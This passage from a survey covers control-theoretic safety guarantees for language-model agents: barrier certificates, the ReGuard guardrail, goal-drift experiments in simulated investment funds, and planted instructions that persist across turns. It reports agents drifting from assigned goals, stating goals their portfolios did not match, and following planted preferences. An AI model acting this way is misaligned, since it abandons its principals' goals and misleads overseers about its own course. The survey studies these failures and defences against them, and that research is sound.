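Even if the local assumption held exactly, the theorem would guarantee only that activations stay in the set where the learned function is non-negative, not that the resulting text is harmless. If that set included a region of activations that produce harmful text, a trajectory could stay in that region throughout without violating the theorem. Tran and colleagues accept this limit and describe their guarantee as conditional on the barriers capturing the intended property.

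High accuracy on test data doesn't remove the problem. An attacker searches for the classifier's mistakes, so it matters little how rare they are among ordinary responses. Corrections also produce activations that the model would not have reached on its own, often close to the boundary, where classifiers tend to be least reliable. The evaluation scored the final responses with a classifier that the paper also cites as a source of training labels. If that classifier consistently misses some kind of harm, the barrier and the evaluation could both miss it.

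### A barrier Lyapunov function that enforces a margin

An ordinary barrier allows the state to come arbitrarily close to the unsafe set. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) requires the state to stay at least a minimum distance from that set.

The state is a set of idealised token representations that change continuously with depth in the network. Depth plays the role of time in the equations, so the theorem applies to a given text as it passes from layer to layer and doesn't model the sampling of successive tokens. A smooth score measures the toxicity of the last token's representation, and the *clearance* c is how far this score lies below a threshold. The controller acts on the first token and affects the last token through the attention between them, so it changes the acceleration of c rather than its speed.

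Let ε be the smallest clearance allowed and c* the clearance the designers would like. Singh and colleagues use the function

V = ln( c / (c − ε) )

which grows without limit as c falls towards ε. They require V′ ≤ −β(V(c) − V(c*)), where β is a positive rate. With ε = 0.1, c* = 0.3 and β = 2, a clearance of 0.2 must grow at a rate of at least 0.115. At 0.3 the required rate is zero.

They prove that the clearance never falls below its starting value or c*, whichever is smaller. The proof assumes that

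- the toxicity score is twice differentiable and its slope never vanishes,
- the first token always has enough influence on the last,
- the controller can act with unlimited force and updates continuously,
- the clearance starts above ε and, if it is below c*, is already growing fast enough.

The guarantee no longer applies if the state leaves the region where the conditions on slope and influence hold. The equations also omit a real network's separate layers and the causal mask, which prevents tokens from attending to later ones.

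The experiment used two tokens that move on a circle. A direction counts as toxic if it is more than 60 degrees from a fixed safe direction. In 150 trials without disturbance, the state never crossed the toxicity threshold with either the new controller or an ordinary barrier. The median closest approach was 0.34 with the new controller and 0.08 with the ordinary barrier. The new controller used about 56 times as much control effort, and the clearance still fell below ε in 1.3% of trials. Singh and colleagues suspect this happened because the simulation uses finite time steps, which the theorem does not cover, but they haven't confirmed it. Under adversarial disturbances of up to 0.1, the state crossed the threshold in 18% of trials with the new controller and 55% with the ordinary barrier. Singh and colleagues do not claim that these results apply to deployed language models.

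A margin could in principle make up for an imperfect classifier. Singh and colleagues show that if a smooth score differs from another classifier's score by at most η everywhere, a margin of ε on the smooth score guarantees a margin of at least ε − η on the other. The same argument would cover actual harm if someone could bound the classifier's error about harm at every state, but nobody has such a bound.

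### A guardrail trained on outcomes

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) presents ReGuard, a method that trains on outcomes in a simulated world rather than on labelled text. ReGuard distinguishes the world state s, which might contain a car's position, from the agent's own state z, which is its recent history of text. The designers define safety on s, using a margin ℓ that is negative after a failure. For a car, ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the price of the cart.

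Like the earlier safety value functions, V(z) records the worst moment of a trajectory, here the smallest margin if the agent does its best to avoid failure. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. ReGuard learns a discounted version, Q(z, a), which evaluates each action a:

Q(z, a) = (1 − g)ℓ(s⁺) + g·min(ℓ(s⁺), max Q(z⁺, a⁺))

Here s⁺ and z⁺ are the next states, the maximum is over the next action a⁺, and g is the discount factor. While the agent runs, an action with positive Q goes ahead. Otherwise the guardrail substitutes an action with a high Q. Most guardrails for language models simply refuse, which does not help if a car is already heading for a wall. (The stop command in the previous section likewise helps only where standing still is safe.)

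Pandya and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, as the guardrail. In the driving task, it reads a text summary of the scene and chooses to steer left, right or straight ahead.

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Network that receives the true world state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Policy trained on labels from that network | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
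| Policy trained on labels from a language-model judge | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

For the two policies trained on labels, using a language model's judgements instead of accurate labels nearly halved the success rate.

ReGuard is least reliable where a certificate would matter most, on actions from which its own recovery attempt failed. It predicted failure for only 56% of these actions. Discounting may contribute to the missed failures, as it did in the earlier collision example.

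The other two tests are less informative. In the shopping task, the agent could remove at most five items to bring a cart under $50. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, and the untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded with five. In the third task, the guardrail advised a driver played by another language model. When the guardrail stepped in only at moments it judged dangerous, failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver that listened only to urgent warnings, they fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. But the experimenters told the guardrail the correct manoeuvre, so the task tested how well it could persuade the driver.

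ReGuard's trained guardrail has no formal guarantee. The exact value function would identify every state from which the agent can stay safe, but ReGuard only approximates it, and no verifier has checked the approximation. The theory also assumes that each text history corresponds to one world state, but a summary that omits an obstacle could describe several. Training requires a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which is realistic for collisions and budgets, but many tasks have no such simulator.

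### Agents that leave an assigned goal

All three methods concern safety, and none shows that an agent keeps working towards an assigned goal. The evidence on that question comes from observing agents' behaviour.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent was instructed either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal but contained no instruction to switch. Arike and colleagues measured *goal drift* on a scale from 0 to 1. If an agent put 80% of its budget into stocks that suited its goal without this pressure and 60% with it, the score was 0.2.

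When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift scores after 30 rounds ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Instructions to ignore everything except the assigned goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

In a harder test, the agent pursued profit for a while as a means to an end and then had to return to minimising emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its new investments in 240 runs, some of which included over 90,000 tokens of profit-seeking, though it sometimes kept a few stocks it should have sold. By the rule from the section on sampling, 240 runs without drift in new investments put an upper bound of about 1.2% on the rate of such failures, but only for that mix of conditions.

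Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. Replacing the profit-seeking phase with filler of equal length mostly produced much less drift, so distance from the original instructions was not the main factor. When they instead replaced the agent's past responses with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense examples. This suggests that the agents copied patterns in their context, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

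Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With profit as the goal, all the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 rounds of pressure, in ten runs each. The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund until it drifted, and they gave its whole context to a newer model with the original instructions still in place. The standard versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. When the inherited context included 32 rounds of a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did.

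The two tests correspond to different claims in control theory. The pressure test starts the agent on course and applies disturbances, while the handover test starts it far off course. A system can pass the first test and fail the second, just as the policy u = −2x keeps the state near zero under small disturbances but cannot bring it back from x = 1.1.

Most models that failed to recover after the longer handover had identified the right goal. They put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the green stocks they had inherited. Their stated goals would have made them look closer to recovery than their portfolios did.

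These rates depend heavily on the setting. In a hospital simulation with five runs per experiment, most of the models recovered fully after a handover. Their assigned goal was to treat insured patients first, and the pressure was to treat the sickest first, so drift was arguably an improvement. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### What a certificate against drift would require

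The share of the portfolio in the wrong stocks looks like a natural Lyapunov function, since it is zero when the agent is on course. A proof would have to show that this share falls, at least on average over a few rounds, from every combination of context, portfolio and market in some region. It would also need a list of permitted messages. Even 100 possible messages per round would allow 10^60 sequences over 30 rounds, of which the experiments sampled a handful. No current verifier can cover the rest, because that would require bounding the output of a network with billions of weights over whole families of texts.

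Wang considers a similar proof and declines to claim it. In these experiments, someone plants false facts, preferences or instructions in an agent's prompt or tools. On Llama-3.1-8B, planted preferences and instructions still shaped every response ten turns later, in ten runs of each kind, while the model consistently corrected planted facts. This looks like a basin of attraction around the planted behaviour. Wang writes down what a proof would need, with V the squared distance from a supposed equilibrium:

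expected change in V ≤ −αV + β

Under some further conditions, the agent would end up within a distance of about √(β/α) of that equilibrium. But nobody can check the inequality, because nobody has access to the true state of a deployed system or the rule by which it changes. Wang therefore presents the idea as an interpretation rather than a theorem. The equilibrium is also the unwanted behaviour, so a proof would show that the agent reliably goes wrong.

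*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses a Lyapunov function to prove stability for a general class of agents. According to the paper, the bounds it assumes may be hard to verify for language models.

Another approach is to keep the language model outside the part that needs a proof. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, Du and Chan (2026) recommend that the model only adjust settings, such as a target temperature, and that a conventional controller with a certificate do the rest. The model's mistakes then count as a disturbance. For example, if the state x follows x′ = −(x − r) and the model always chooses a setting r within 0.2 of the right value, the state ends up within 0.2 of that value. Du and Chan call this a design template rather than a theorem, and they name the lack of Lyapunov proofs for such systems as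 the main gap in the field. The limit of 0.2 is itself a claim about what the language model will do, so a smaller version of the original problem remains. A model that sets r once a minute and exceeds the limit in 1% of calls would exceed it about 14 times a day.

Some properties can be guaranteed without limiting the model's mistakes. If the fund's trading software rejects every purchase outside an approved list, a portfolio of approved stocks stays approved whatever the language model writes. The proof takes one line because it allows for every possible output. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will sell unsuitable stocks it already holds, which many of Menon and colleagues' models failed to do. A rule that sells them automatically would guarantee this, but the guarantee would come from the trading software and would hold even if the language model were pursuing some other goal.
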